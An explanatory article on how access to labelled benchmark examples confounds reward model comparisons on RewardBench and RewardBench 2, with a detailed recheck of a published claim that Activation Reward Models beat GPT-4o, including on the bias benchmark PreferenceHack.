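# How few-shot adaptation confounds reward model benchmark comparisons

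## What reward model benchmarks measure, and what labelled examples change

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt by how well they match stated or learned preferences. Developers of large language models use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In that stage of training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers and to filter training data. A reward model's mistakes affect all these uses, so researchers have built benchmarks that test reward models directly. These benchmarks contain prompts with answers of known quality, and a good reward model gives the better answer the higher score.

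Published comparisons on these benchmarks do not always give every method the same access to labelled examples. Some methods use examples from the benchmark itself, anywhere from a handful to several hundred, to adjust a prompt, some weights or some internal quantity before the test. The methods they are compared with often get none. If the adapted method then scores higher, the method may be better or the labels may have raised its score, and we cannot tell which from the two scores alone. Statisticians call this confounding, because two possible causes of the higher score changed together.

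### How a reward model turns preferences into scores

The usual raw material is the preference pair, a prompt with two answers, one labelled as preferred. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe. A developer copies a trained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, and trains the copy on many preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the numbers to the preferences. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

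$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that the higher-scoring of two answers is preferred depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 50% for a gap of zero, about 73% for a gap of one and about 88% for a gap of two. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves these chances unchanged, so a score of 3.1 means little by itself. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which in practice pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

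A general-purpose language model can do the same job without this training. The developer can show it both answers and ask which is better, or show it one answer at a time and ask for a rating from 1 to 10. A third way is to show it one answer, ask whether the answer is good, and use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the score. *RRC* (2026) uses a similar method as its main baseline, with the predicted probability of the preference token as the reward. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a model that scores one answer at a time pointwise and a model that compares two answers pairwise. Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict.

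These choices change accuracy considerably even without labelled examples. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate four answers per prompt from 1 to 10. With one rating per answer, 20.4% of the prompts ended in a tie, which they counted as an error, and accuracy was 71.7%. Averaging eight ratings per answer cut the ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy to 81.5%. The order of the answers also matters. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, found that swapping the answers changed the decision of the language model Qwen3-8B on 22% of items, compared with 0.2% for a trained reward model that scores each answer separately. A comparison that prompts the language model judge only once per answer may therefore understate its accuracy by about ten points, separately from any effect of labelled examples.

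### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before 2024, developers mostly tested a reward model on held-out parts of the preference data behind earlier RLHF runs. Human annotators disagree so often on that data that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to get around the problem, with pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. Its four main sections hold 2,985 pairs:

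- Chat (358 pairs) sets good replies to open-ended requests against clearly weaker ones.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers a refusal to a dangerous request and a real answer to a harmless request that only sounds dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct mathematics with incorrect.

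The reward model scores the two answers in a pair separately and gets the pair right if the preferred answer scores higher. Random guessing would get half the pairs right. Every prompt within a section counts equally, except in Reasoning, where the 447 mathematics pairs are given extra weight so that together they count as much as the 984 code pairs. The original overall score also includes a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. Later papers often leave this section out, which raises the score of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model in the original paper, from 89.0 to 90.8.

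RewardBench soon became easy for strong models, and many of its prompts came from evaluations that developers already used for other purposes. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that real people had put to chatbots. The prompts cover six domains, which are factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus, meaning whether the answer stays on the question (495), and ties (102). In every domain except ties, each prompt comes with four answers, one of them correct, so guessing gives 25%. Ties questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers, and a model does well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strong preferences among the right ones. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on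 RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate closely with how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. The scores are a weaker guide to performance in RLHF, because a reward model can do markedly worse than its score suggests when its base model comes from a different family than the language model being trained.

The best score in the 2025 paper was 84.1. By late 2026 the top score was at least 90.7, which *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported in February for its system, OpenRS. OpenRS has an unmodified language model write criteria for each pair of answers and judge the pair by them. Several later systems score in the mid-80s. One of them, Eval-Skill (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Rubrics*), uses labelled cases to write a page of judging instructions for each domain.

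| System | Score | What the score covers | Labels from RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Malik and colleagues) | 84.1 | six domains, equal weight | none reported |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (Chen and colleagues) | 85.0 | default score | none reported |
| Small judge, eight ratings and a one-sentence criterion (Lail and Markham) | 85.8 | Ties left out | none for training |
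| Eval-Skill with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Yue and colleagues) | 86.8 | five domains, equal weight, Ties left out | 100 per domain |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B (Jia and colleagues) | 90.7 | default score | none; about 2,000 pairs from elsewhere |

That table is not a reliable ranking, because the overall scores depend on how the domains are weighted. The domains differ greatly in size, and equal weighting makes one instruction-following prompt count as much as three focus prompts. For the Skywork model in the first row, weighting the published domain scores equally gives 84.1 with Ties and 84.7 without. If every prompt outside Ties counts the same, the same answers give 89.2. Format has an even larger effect. Nandakishore measured 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model when it had to pick one answer from four, and 95.0% when each item became a set of pairs.

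The last column matters most for the rest of this subject. Jia and colleagues refined OpenRS's general instructions by trying out edits and keeping those that agreed best with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. Without that refinement, OpenRS scored 85.4. Those pairs do not overlap with RewardBench 2, so OpenRS's 90.7 is a zero-shot score, meaning that the method used no labelled examples from the test distribution. Eval-Skill did use such examples to reach 86.8.

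### What a few labels can do

A method can use labelled examples from the benchmark's own distribution (adaptation examples) in several ways. The simplest is to put them in the prompt, so that the language model has a few past verdicts in context when it judges a new item. Light fine-tuning changes a small share of the model's weights to fit the examples. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector computed from the examples to the model's internal activations as it processes a new item. Activation Reward Models, which the next section examines, use activation steering. Developers can also fit a user vector, a short list of numbers that describes one person's taste, to that person's choices while keeping the shared reward model fixed.

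All of these can teach a model something about what people prefer, but they can also teach it how this particular benchmark works. In RewardBench's Safety section, going by the descriptions of its subsets, the refusal is the right choice for 490 of the 740 prompts, so a method that learned only "prefer the refusal" would score 66%. That rule is at least related to safety. Length is less related to quality, but it also predicts labels. Nandakishore found that always choosing the longer answer is right for just 41.8% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would be right for about 58%. Without examples, a model has no basis for favouring shorter answers, but a hundred independent labelled pairs would show that they are more often correct more than nine times in ten. A feature like this, which predicts the label because of how the benchmark was built, is a shortcut, and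 a method can learn it without getting better at judging answers elsewhere.

### Levels of access to the test distribution

"Few-shot" and "zero-shot" are too coarse to describe what information a method had access to before the test. The levels below are ordered from no access to full access.

The lowest level of access to a benchmark is none, and the next is a description of the task. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the judge's prompt depending on the item's category, for instance that the mathematical reasoning should be valid and the final answer accurate. They fixed the sentences before collecting any data. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% with one rating per answer, and by 12 points in mathematics. The judge saw no labels, but the added sentence told it each item's category, so comparing it with a method that lacked this information is not entirely fair.

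A transductive method processes the unlabelled test prompts and answers, often as a batch, before it predicts their labels. This gives it information about the test distribution that a model scoring one item at a time does not have.

Labels can also affect results through the choice of settings. In oracle selection, a developer tries, say, twenty prompts or checkpoints, measures each on labelled data from the test distribution and keeps the best. People easily forget to count these labels because they don't change any weights. Choosing between prompts this way can change accuracy, but some other uses of labels cannot. Nandakishore set aside 30% of the items to correct a judge's confidence with one temperature, a constant that divides all its scores. This cannot change which answer scores highest, so it cannot change accuracy.

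Labels for training are the familiar case. Yue and colleagues drew 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains, used them to write and select judging instructions, and kept the remaining cases for the test. Counting is harder when the examples change from item to item. In another of their experiments, Lail and Markham showed the judge one scored reference answer, picked at random from the same category and known to be correct or incorrect. Each judgement drew on one label. Over 1,753 items, though, independent random draws would touch about 63% of the benchmark, or some 1,100 labels. The label budget is the number of labelled examples from the test distribution that a method uses for any purpose, the choice of settings included, and on that count the experiment's budget is large even though each prompt looks like one-shot. (The benefit was small: one or two points with a single rating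 per answer, nothing measurable with eight.)

In the most extreme case, the data used to train or adapt the method includes the scored items themselves, usually by accident. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data, a popular training set for reward models, dropped 4,957 pairs because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

Reference answers and constraints supplied for each item do not fit on this scale. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has a reference answer for every query and compares judges with and without it. Skill-RM can also use constraints or references for each item, which raised its average over three benchmarks from 86.2 to 89.1. Chen and colleagues list those results in separate rows because the extra evidence goes beyond the benchmarks' default protocol. Results that use labelled examples should be listed separately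 for the same reason.

Machine learning has long had names for most of these situations. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies them by the data a learner gets during training. Suppose there are one or more training domains and one test domain, and the learner must predict labels for the test domain. In domain generalization, the learner gets labelled data from the training domains and nothing from the test domain. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled data from the test domain. In transfer learning, the learner gets labelled data from the test domain and, in the paper's table, only unlabelled data from the training domains.

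| Access to the test distribution | Label budget | Nearest setup in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | domain generalization |
| Task description | 0 | domain generalization, plus a hint |
| Unlabelled test inputs | 0 | domain adaptation |
| Labels for choosing settings | every label consulted | domain generalization with oracle selection |
| Labels for training | every label used | transfer learning |
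| The scored items themselves | up to the whole benchmark | no counterpart |

Few-shot reward models do not match the transfer learning row exactly. A reward model that adapts to a few benchmark labels has normally already trained on many labelled pairs from other sources, which is more labelled data than that row allows. Even so, few-shot and zero-shot reward models are solving different problems, and a researcher in domain generalization would not put them in one column without a warning.

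### Splitting the gap between two scores

Write A(m, k) for the accuracy of method m with a label budget of k, measured on test items that are not among the k. The comparison in question pits method a with k labels against method b with none, and reports A(a, k) − A(b, 0). Subtract and add the missing quantity A(b, k), the accuracy b would have had with the same labels:

$$A(a,k) - A(b,0) = \underbrace{[A(a,k) - A(b,k)]}_{\text{the method's advantage}} + \underbrace{[A(b,k) - A(b,0)]}_{\text{the labels' advantage}}$$

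The equation holds for any values because A(b, k) cancels. It shows that the left-hand side is the sum of the method's contribution and the labels' contribution. If a paper reports only that sum, any split between the two is consistent with its result.

An invented example makes this concrete. Two methods are equally good with no labels, and they are equally good with 32:

| | 0 labels | 32 labels |
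|---|---|---|
| Method a | 76 | 80 |
| Method b | 76 | 80 |

A paper that introduces method a reports that a scores 80 with 32 labels and method b scores 76 as released, so a appears to be four points better. But b also scores 80 with the same 32 labels. The four-point difference is therefore (80 − 80) + (80 − 76) = 0 + 4, where the first term compares the two methods with equal labels and the second is b's gain from the labels. The labels account for the whole lead. A paper introducing b could just as truthfully have reported a four-point lead for b by comparing b with 32 labels to a as released.

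Eval-Skill shows how much the missing cell, A(b, k), can matter in practice. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, Yue and colleagues report 68.27 for the plain judge and 86.78 with Eval-Skill, a gap of 18.51 points. They also report 84.91 for a "naive skill", a simpler set of judging instructions made without Eval-Skill's search. If the naive skill used the same 100 cases per domain, its score can stand in for A(b, k). The search would then account for 1.87 points of the gap, and turning labels into instructions in the obvious way would account for the other 16.64. With the weaker Qwen3-8B as the judge, the same calculation attributes 7.56 points to the search and 5.88 to the labels. If the naive skill used no labels, neither split holds, and most of the gain with DeepSeek would require no labels. Either way, comparing Eval-Skill with the plain judge cannot show how good the search is.

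A(b, k) depends on how b uses the labels. If an evaluator can reach a closed model only through a prompt, the examples can still go in that prompt, but a poor choice of format would make A(b, k) too low and bias the comparison toward a. A(b, k) must also be measured, because labels do not always help. When Nandakishore trained new output layers for an embedding-based judge on 10,000 preference pairs from outside the benchmarks, accuracy rose by 5.4 points on RewardBench 2 pairs and fell by 2.8 on the original RewardBench. Those labels came from a different distribution, and labels from the benchmark itself would probably do better, though this has not been tested.

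One could also split the gap using A(a, 0), the new method's accuracy without labels. This gives [A(a, k) − A(a, 0)] + [A(a, 0) − A(b, 0)], which is a's gain from the labels plus its lead over b without them. The two splits agree only if both methods gain equally from labels. The first split is usually more practical because almost any baseline can use a few examples, whereas some methods can't be used without labels (a user vector, for example, has to be computed from somebody's choices).

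### What the score is supposed to show

Which numbers an evaluator needs depends on the question. Here is a second invented pair of methods, again with a reported gap of four points between a with labels and b without:

| | 0 labels | 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Method a | 70 | 80 |
| Method b | 76 | 79 |

Direct evaluation scores each reward model as released, with no preparation by the evaluator. It measures the performance a developer needs when they want to download a model and put it straight into RLHF, with no labels for the task. The left column shows these scores, and model b leads by six points.

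A company that serves people with different tastes, and gets a few choices from each new user, wants to know how fast A(m, k) rises as k grows. Method a gains ten points from 32 labels and method b gains three. These gains are weak evidence about speed because they cover only one value of k, and a curve that rises early can meet one that rises late at k = 32. A large gain can also come from a low starting score, since a model that gets the answer format wrong without examples may gain ten points just by learning the format.

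Someone who has the 32 labels and will use them whichever method wins should compare performance after adaptation, shown in the right column, where a leads by one point. On a test of a thousand items, that lead could easily be noise. Train-before-test generalizes this comparison by giving every model the same task-specific training before scoring it.

So b is better as released, a improves faster with labelled examples, and the two are nearly level after adaptation. The reported four-point gap, 80 against 76, measures none of these differences because it compares a after adaptation with b as released. That comparison is relevant to a buyer choosing between collecting labels for a and using b without any, but a buyer who can collect 32 labels for a can nearly always use them for b as well.

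## Checking a published comparison of Activation Reward Models with GPT-4o

An Activation Reward Model (Activation RM) is an ordinary language model that a developer has steered with a few labelled preferences, without changing its weights, so that it can score answers. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method beats zero-shot and few-shot baselines on standard benchmarks and surpasses GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on PreferenceHack, a benchmark that Chai and colleagues built. Their models had labelled examples from PreferenceHack and GPT-4o apparently had none, but the paper includes enough numbers to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the method fairly well.

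The paper came out as a preprint in 2025 and in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue, in July 2026. The published abstract still includes the claim about GPT-4o and also describes the method as robust to noisy examples and spurious reward signals. All the scores and splits below come from the preprint, and anyone quoting them should check them against the published tables.

### How an Activation Reward Model scores an answer

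A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. Each head outputs a list of numbers called its activation. The method is based on the idea that the average activation over several examples of a task is a compact summary of the task. A developer can later insert that summary into the model instead of showing it the examples again.

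1. The developer turns the adaptation examples into prompts that ask for a judgement, runs the model on them, and records the activation of every attention head at the last token. Averaging over the N prompts gives one vector per head, $\mu_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_h(e_i)$, where $z_h(e_i)$ is the activation of head h on prompt i.
2. Only some heads carry useful information about the task, so the developer searches for them with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error rule from reinforcement learning. The search draws a random set of heads, inserts their averages, and checks how well the model now predicts the known labels. Heads in successful sets become more likely to appear in later draws.
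3. For a new prompt x and answer y, the developer overwrites the activations of the chosen heads S with the stored averages and leaves the rest of the model alone.
4. The reward is the probability that the steered model gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether the answer is good:

$$r(x,y) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x, y;\ z_h \leftarrow \mu_h \text{ for } h \in S)$$

The labels do two jobs here, since they shape the averages and they also decide which heads to use. Both count towards the label budget. (The wording of the question seems to vary. The authors' code for probability-based scoring on RewardBench puts both answers into one prompt and asks for "A" or "B".)

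People outside OpenAI can't steer GPT-4o this way, because the method needs access to the model's activations, but they could still include the same labels in its prompt.

### Who saw which labels

Chai and colleagues put the first 130 examples of each RewardBench section into a pool for adaptation, 520 labelled pairs in total, and tested on the remaining 2,465. The reported percentages are consistent with this split. The zero-shot judge's 71.97% is 1,774 correct answers out of 2,465, and its four section scores also correspond to whole numbers of pairs. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that handles text and images.

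| Method | Labels it could use, per section | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | 0 | 71.97 |
| Majority vote of three judgements | 0 | 71.52 |
| Zero-shot probability scoring | 0 | 50.06 |
| Judge with 8 examples in the prompt | 8 at a time, from the pool of 130 | 74.56 |
| Sparse Attention Vectors (SAV) | examples from the same pool | 74.50 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.56 |
| Activation RM | 12 | 76.06 |
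| Activation RM | 130 | 77.24 |
| GPT-4o | none reported | 87.63 |

SAV builds a classifier from the attention-head activations of labelled examples. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights.

The judge sees eight labeled examples with each prompt, but across all prompts it uses closer to 130 than to eight, because the code that Chai and colleagues published draws a new random set from the pool for each prompt.

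Activation RMs also get extra information besides the labels. The model is steered separately for each group of items, so on the Safety test it uses activations computed from Safety examples. In effect, it gets information about which section an item comes from, which a general judging prompt doesn't provide.

GPT-4o was very probably zero-shot in this comparison, though confirmation from Chai and colleagues would be stronger evidence. They call it "a reference closed-source result" and don't say how many examples it got, but its score of 87.63 is close to that of an ordinary zero-shot judge. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists section scores of 96.1, 76.1, 86.6 and 88.1 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, used as a plain judge. Weighted by the number of test pairs in each section here, those scores average 86.9. Lambert and colleagues measured 96.6 on Chat for an earlier version.

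GPT-4o's zero-shot score also varies with the set-up. *RevisEval* (2024) reports 91.96 for GPT-4o as a plain judge on RewardBench, about five points above the *ReasonGRM* figure. This gap is roughly as large as Qwen's entire gain from Activation RMs.

On RewardBench, at least, the missing labels do not put the new method ahead of GPT-4o, which still scores higher. The method narrows the gap by about a third, from 15.66 points to 10.39, although Chai and colleagues write that it "closes the gap".

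### How much of the RewardBench gain belongs to the method

LoRA, which used the same labels, is the obvious baseline for splitting the gain between labels and method. The Activation RM beats the zero-shot judge by 5.27 points, and

$$77.24 - 71.97 = (77.24 - 73.56) + (73.56 - 71.97) = 3.68 + 1.59$$

On these figures the method contributes 3.68 points and the labels 1.59.

The LoRA figures contain errors. The section scores are 77.50 on Safety, 92.41 on Chat, 59.44 on Chat Hard and 72.40 on Reasoning. Their mean is 75.44, but the table lists this macro average as 73.51. Weighted by the number of test pairs in each section, the overall score should be 73.80 instead of 73.56. The section scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs, since 92.41% of the 228 Chat pairs is 210.7 pairs. Averaging over several runs would explain the fractions, but not the two wrong averages. SAV's section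 scores also imply fractions of pairs. The scores for the eight-example judge, the zero-shot judge and the Activation RM all correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so the eight-example judge is the safest of the three labelled baselines.

Here is the Activation RM's lead over each of them, first with all test pairs pooled and then with the four sections weighted equally:

| Baseline | Lead, pairs pooled | Lead, sections equal |
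|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge (no labels) | 5.27 | 3.85 |
| LoRA, averages as printed | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| LoRA, averages recomputed | 3.44 | 1.73 |
| SAV, as printed | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Judge with 8 examples | 2.68 | 1.65 |

With the eight-example judge as the baseline, the labels account for about half of the pooled gain and more than half of the equally weighted gain. The method still leads in every row, but a lead of a point or two on a test of this size is close to noise.

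The Activation RM's lead over the eight-example judge is also uneven. It gets 76 more pairs right in Reasoning and 16 more in Chat, but 14 fewer in Chat Hard and about 12 fewer in Safety. The Safety difference is inferred from the judge's averages, which imply a Safety score of 80.0, compared with 78.03 for the Activation RM.

A labelled baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it. Chai and colleagues describe only one LoRA configuration, with matrices of rank 16 and three passes over the 130 examples. A better configuration might narrow the gap, and they already describe the two methods' performance as similar. Other results suggest that which method does better depends on the data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compares a LoRA classifier with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's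 activations, using the same 500 labels for both. With Qwen 3 0.6B as the base model, the probe scored higher on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF (57.7 to 56.5) and UltraFeedback (62.1 to 57.2), while LoRA scored higher on the third, Nectar (85.5 to 75.3).

### What the first twelve examples teach

Twelve examples per section raise Qwen's score from 71.97 to 76.06, which is 4.09 of the 5.27 points gained. The other 118 examples add 1.18 points, or 29 more correct answers in 2,465. The score doesn't rise steadily between those two points. It is 76.67 with 20 examples, 75.98 with 40 and 76.88 with 80. The label budget of the twelve-example run is twelve only if the search for heads used the same twelve examples. Most of the improvement comes before the first point on Chai and colleagues' curve, although they conclude that performance scales with the number of examples.

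An appendix reports results for different numbers of examples in each prompt used to compute the activations. Qwen scores 75.82 with two examples and 75.46 with twelve. Its reported score with eight is 64.91, but all six numbers in that row are identical to those for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with four examples, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

Twelve pairs may well teach a model what kind of question it is answering and how to express the verdict, but they can hardly teach it what correct code looks like. The best evidence for this comes from the zero-shot probability scorer, which reads the probability of an answer token much as an Activation RM does, but without steering. It scores 50.06, which is chance, whereas the same model scores 71.97 when a prompt asks for a verdict in words. Most of the gap between 50 and 76 is therefore ability that Qwen already had but the probability scorer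 did not bring out.

Results for a closely related model support the same conclusion. *S2J* (2025) reports an average of 79.1 on the full RewardBench for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model of the same generation and size, using a different prompt and no adaptation to the benchmark. The adapted vision-language model averages 77.17 over the four sections and scores lower than the text-only model in each. For a reader who only needs a good small judge for text, switching to the text-only model would work better than collecting labels to adapt the vision-language model.

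Galatolo and Beloucif offer an explanation of how a model can have such ability without showing it. When they asked Qwen 3 0.6B to judge pairs from Nectar, it was right 49.8% of the time, but a probe on the same model's activations reached 75.3%. Automatic prompt optimization changed the small model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Larger models did not need the probe on that dataset. Qwen 3 14B reached 89.9% with an ordinary prompt. So a few labels can help a weak judge a great deal by making its existing knowledge readable from its activations, but they may help much less with a model like GPT-4o, which already expresses its judgements well.

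Besides format, a few labels can also teach a shortcut. The Activation RM gets 130 more RewardBench pairs right than the zero-shot judge, with 107 of the additional pairs in Reasoning and only 13 in Safety. This fits poorly with the explanation in *Activation Reward Models* that labels help most on well-specified tasks such as safety and least on broad ones such as mathematics. The mathematics pairs in Reasoning do contain a style cue. *AceMath* (2024) points out that a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed. A steered model could learn this cue, but only if the first 130 Reasoning examples include mathematics, which depends on the order of the file.

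A clearer hint comes from the weakest model in the paper, Granite-vision-3.1-2b, which scores 50.71 overall as a zero-shot judge, close to chance. Steering raises its Safety score from 52.13 to 69.84, while Chat Hard falls to 47.24 and Reasoning rises only to 53.42. The new Safety score is close to the 66% that the rule "prefer the refusal" would earn. Since the steered model is still near chance on Chat Hard and Reasoning, it has probably learned something close to that rule.

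The multimodal results are similar. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 preference pairs about images. Its safety category includes 508 pairs on social bias, with questions such as "Is this person rich or poor?", and the preferred answer is always "unclear". The other 500 safety pairs are about whether a meme is hateful. Chai and colleagues' Safety scores for Qwen all correspond to whole numbers out of 378, which is 508 minus the 130 adaptation examples. Their Safety test therefore evidently consists of the bias pairs alone, and a judge that always chose "unclear" would get every pair right. Zero-shot Qwen gets 301 of the 378 right, the Activation RM 371, and SAV all 378. Across the whole multimodal test of 3,801 pairs, the Activation RM gets 91 more right than the zero-shot judge, and 70 of those 91 come from the bias questions.

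Repeating the twelve-example run with shuffled labels would take little effort and would help separate the effect of format from what the model learns about preferences. The shuffled examples would still show the model what the task looks like but not which answers people prefer, so any remaining gain would be due to format. The robustness to noisy examples mentioned in the ACL abstract would make sense if format mattered a lot, though averaging over many examples would also produce it.

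### PreferenceHack

The claim that Activation Reward Models surpass GPT-4o is about PreferenceHack, a benchmark that tests whether superficial features mislead a reward model. In each pair, one answer is good and the other has an artificial flaw that earlier reward models tended to favor. The benchmark has six splits (seven according to the preprint's main text), each with 80 examples for adaptation and 920 for testing.

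The length split compares two summaries of a Reddit post. The preferred summary is short and written by a person. The other is by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which was prompted to be repetitive and to write about five sentences. For the format split, GPT-4o-mini turned a rejected chatbot reply into an unhelpful list beginning "First" and "Second". For the positivity split, it made a good answer upbeat and flattering and removed the useful information. Three more splits do the same with image captions, except that the flawed caption also describes the picture incorrectly.

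The wrong answer always has the extra length, list format or cheerful tone. In the length split, a method that learned only to choose the shorter summary should therefore score close to 100%. The adaptation and test examples are constructed the same way, and 80 labels are plenty to learn such a rule.

This makes it hard to tell an unbiased judge from one with the opposite bias. A language model trained against a reward model that prefers short answers would give answers that are too short. A version of the split in which the longer answer is right half the time would reveal this bias, because always picking the shorter or the longer answer would score 50%.

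A low score on the length split also may not always reflect mistakes by the judge. Under the paper's prompt, judges should not let length, style or tone bias them, but they should also consider depth and level of detail. A five-sentence summary, even a repetitive one, can cover more of a post than a single line. Some of the disagreement with the labels may therefore come from a reasonable reading of those instructions.

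### Reversing GPT-4o's verdicts

On the length split, GPT-4o scores 3.91%, zero-shot Qwen scores 1.41%, and the Activation RM version of Qwen scores 78.37%. The Activation RM's lead over GPT-4o is more than 74 points, by far the largest in the paper.

But a judge that is wrong 96% of the time is very informative, because anyone with a few labels could notice the pattern and reverse its verdicts. That would give GPT-4o about 96.1% and zero-shot Qwen about 98.6%, both well above the Activation RM. Five labelled pairs would be enough, because at its error rate GPT-4o would misjudge most of the five in more than 99.9% of random draws.

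Reversing verdicts helps only if the low score comes from wrong verdicts. The scoring presumably marks replies with no readable verdict as wrong, and reversal can't make them right. If a judge gets a% right and u% of its replies are unreadable, its reversed score is 100 − a − u. GPT-4o's reversed score on the length split would fall below 78.37% only if u exceeded 17.7%, which seems unlikely. GPT-4o gets 92.39% right on the positivity split, so at most 7.6% of its replies there can be unreadable. If the same limit held for the length split, the reversed score would still be at least 88.5%.

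The next table applies this baseline to all six splits. The baseline keeps GPT-4o's verdicts on splits where more than half are right and reverses them on the others, assuming that every reply is readable. The last two columns show methods that used labels with Qwen.

| Split | GPT-4o as reported | GPT-4o, kept or reversed | SAV | Activation RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.91 | 96.09 (reversed) | 73.50 | 78.37 |
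| Format | 48.04 | 51.96 (reversed) | 65.75 | 68.26 |
| Positivity | 92.39 | 92.39 | 93.80 | 96.74 |
| Image and length | 22.35 | 77.65 (reversed) | 78.65 | 84.25 |
| Image and format | 55.78 | 55.78 | 70.35 | 75.50 |
| Image and positivity | 87.65 | 87.65 | 88.90 | 91.80 |
| Mean | 51.69 | 76.92 | 78.49 | 82.49 |

Reversal wins only on the length split. On images with length bias it reaches 77.65, still 6.6 points behind the Activation RM, and on the two format splits GPT-4o is so close to chance that neither direction helps. Reversing zero-shot Qwen's own verdicts gives a similar picture, with 81.25 against 84.25 on images with length. On average, though, a single yes-or-no decision per split cuts the Activation RM's lead over GPT-4o from 30.8 points to 5.6. (The image scores of GPT-4o and the Activation RM do not correspond to whole numbers out of 920, so those splits may have had a different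 size.)

With LLaVA as the base model, reversal does even better. Zero-shot LLaVA gets 14.46% on the length split, so its reversed score would be 85.54%, while the Activation RM built on it gets 49.24%. On images with length, the reversed score is 71.70% and the Activation RM gets 65.70%.

Reversal is useless as a reward model, since applying it to GPT-4o on RewardBench would turn 87.63% into about 12%. It still works as a check because it uses labels without adding any ability to judge answers, so a high score on a benchmark where reversal reaches 96% cannot demonstrate that ability. Reversal also gives a lower bound on what GPT-4o could achieve on the length split with the labels.

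SAV allows a more conventional comparison because it had access to labels from the same pool as the Activation RM. On the length split, it scores 4.87 points lower than the Activation RM. The Activation RM beats the zero-shot judge by 76.96 points on that split, so by this measure 72.09 points of that gain come from having labels.

Putting the examples in the prompt works much less well. Eight examples raise Qwen's score on the length split only from 1.41 to 8.70. Part of the reason could be that the prompt contradicts its own examples. It asks for an explanation and then a verdict in single square brackets, but the worked examples show a verdict in double brackets with no explanation. Chai and colleagues warn that typesetting may have altered such details, so the code they ran may not have this mismatch.

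It is hard to predict from other work how GPT-4o would respond to labelled examples in its prompt. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples while it rated answers to school mathematics problems, and its ratings became more consistent. But a model generated the ratings and reasons in those examples, with no human labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that with examples, GPT-4, an older model, gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%. Its agreement with human judges stayed about the same. Neither experiment involved a judge that was wrong nearly every time for one visible reason.

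### Which claims survive

Chai and colleagues were right to keep test items out of the adaptation pool, let the other few-shot methods draw on that pool, and label GPT-4o a reference result. They were also open about the purpose of PreferenceHack, which is to measure how quickly a reward model can adapt to a newly discovered exploit when given a few examples. This is worth measuring, since *One Bias After Another* finds that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five strong reward models despite the work done to remove them. It also finds that a simple correction with few labels can reduce biases that come from spurious correlations. Galatolo and Beloucif found that, on preferences from a culturally diverse group of people, ordinary alignment training shrank or erased the difference between chosen and rejected answers in a model's activations, so a standard judge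 may be a poor starting point in such cases.

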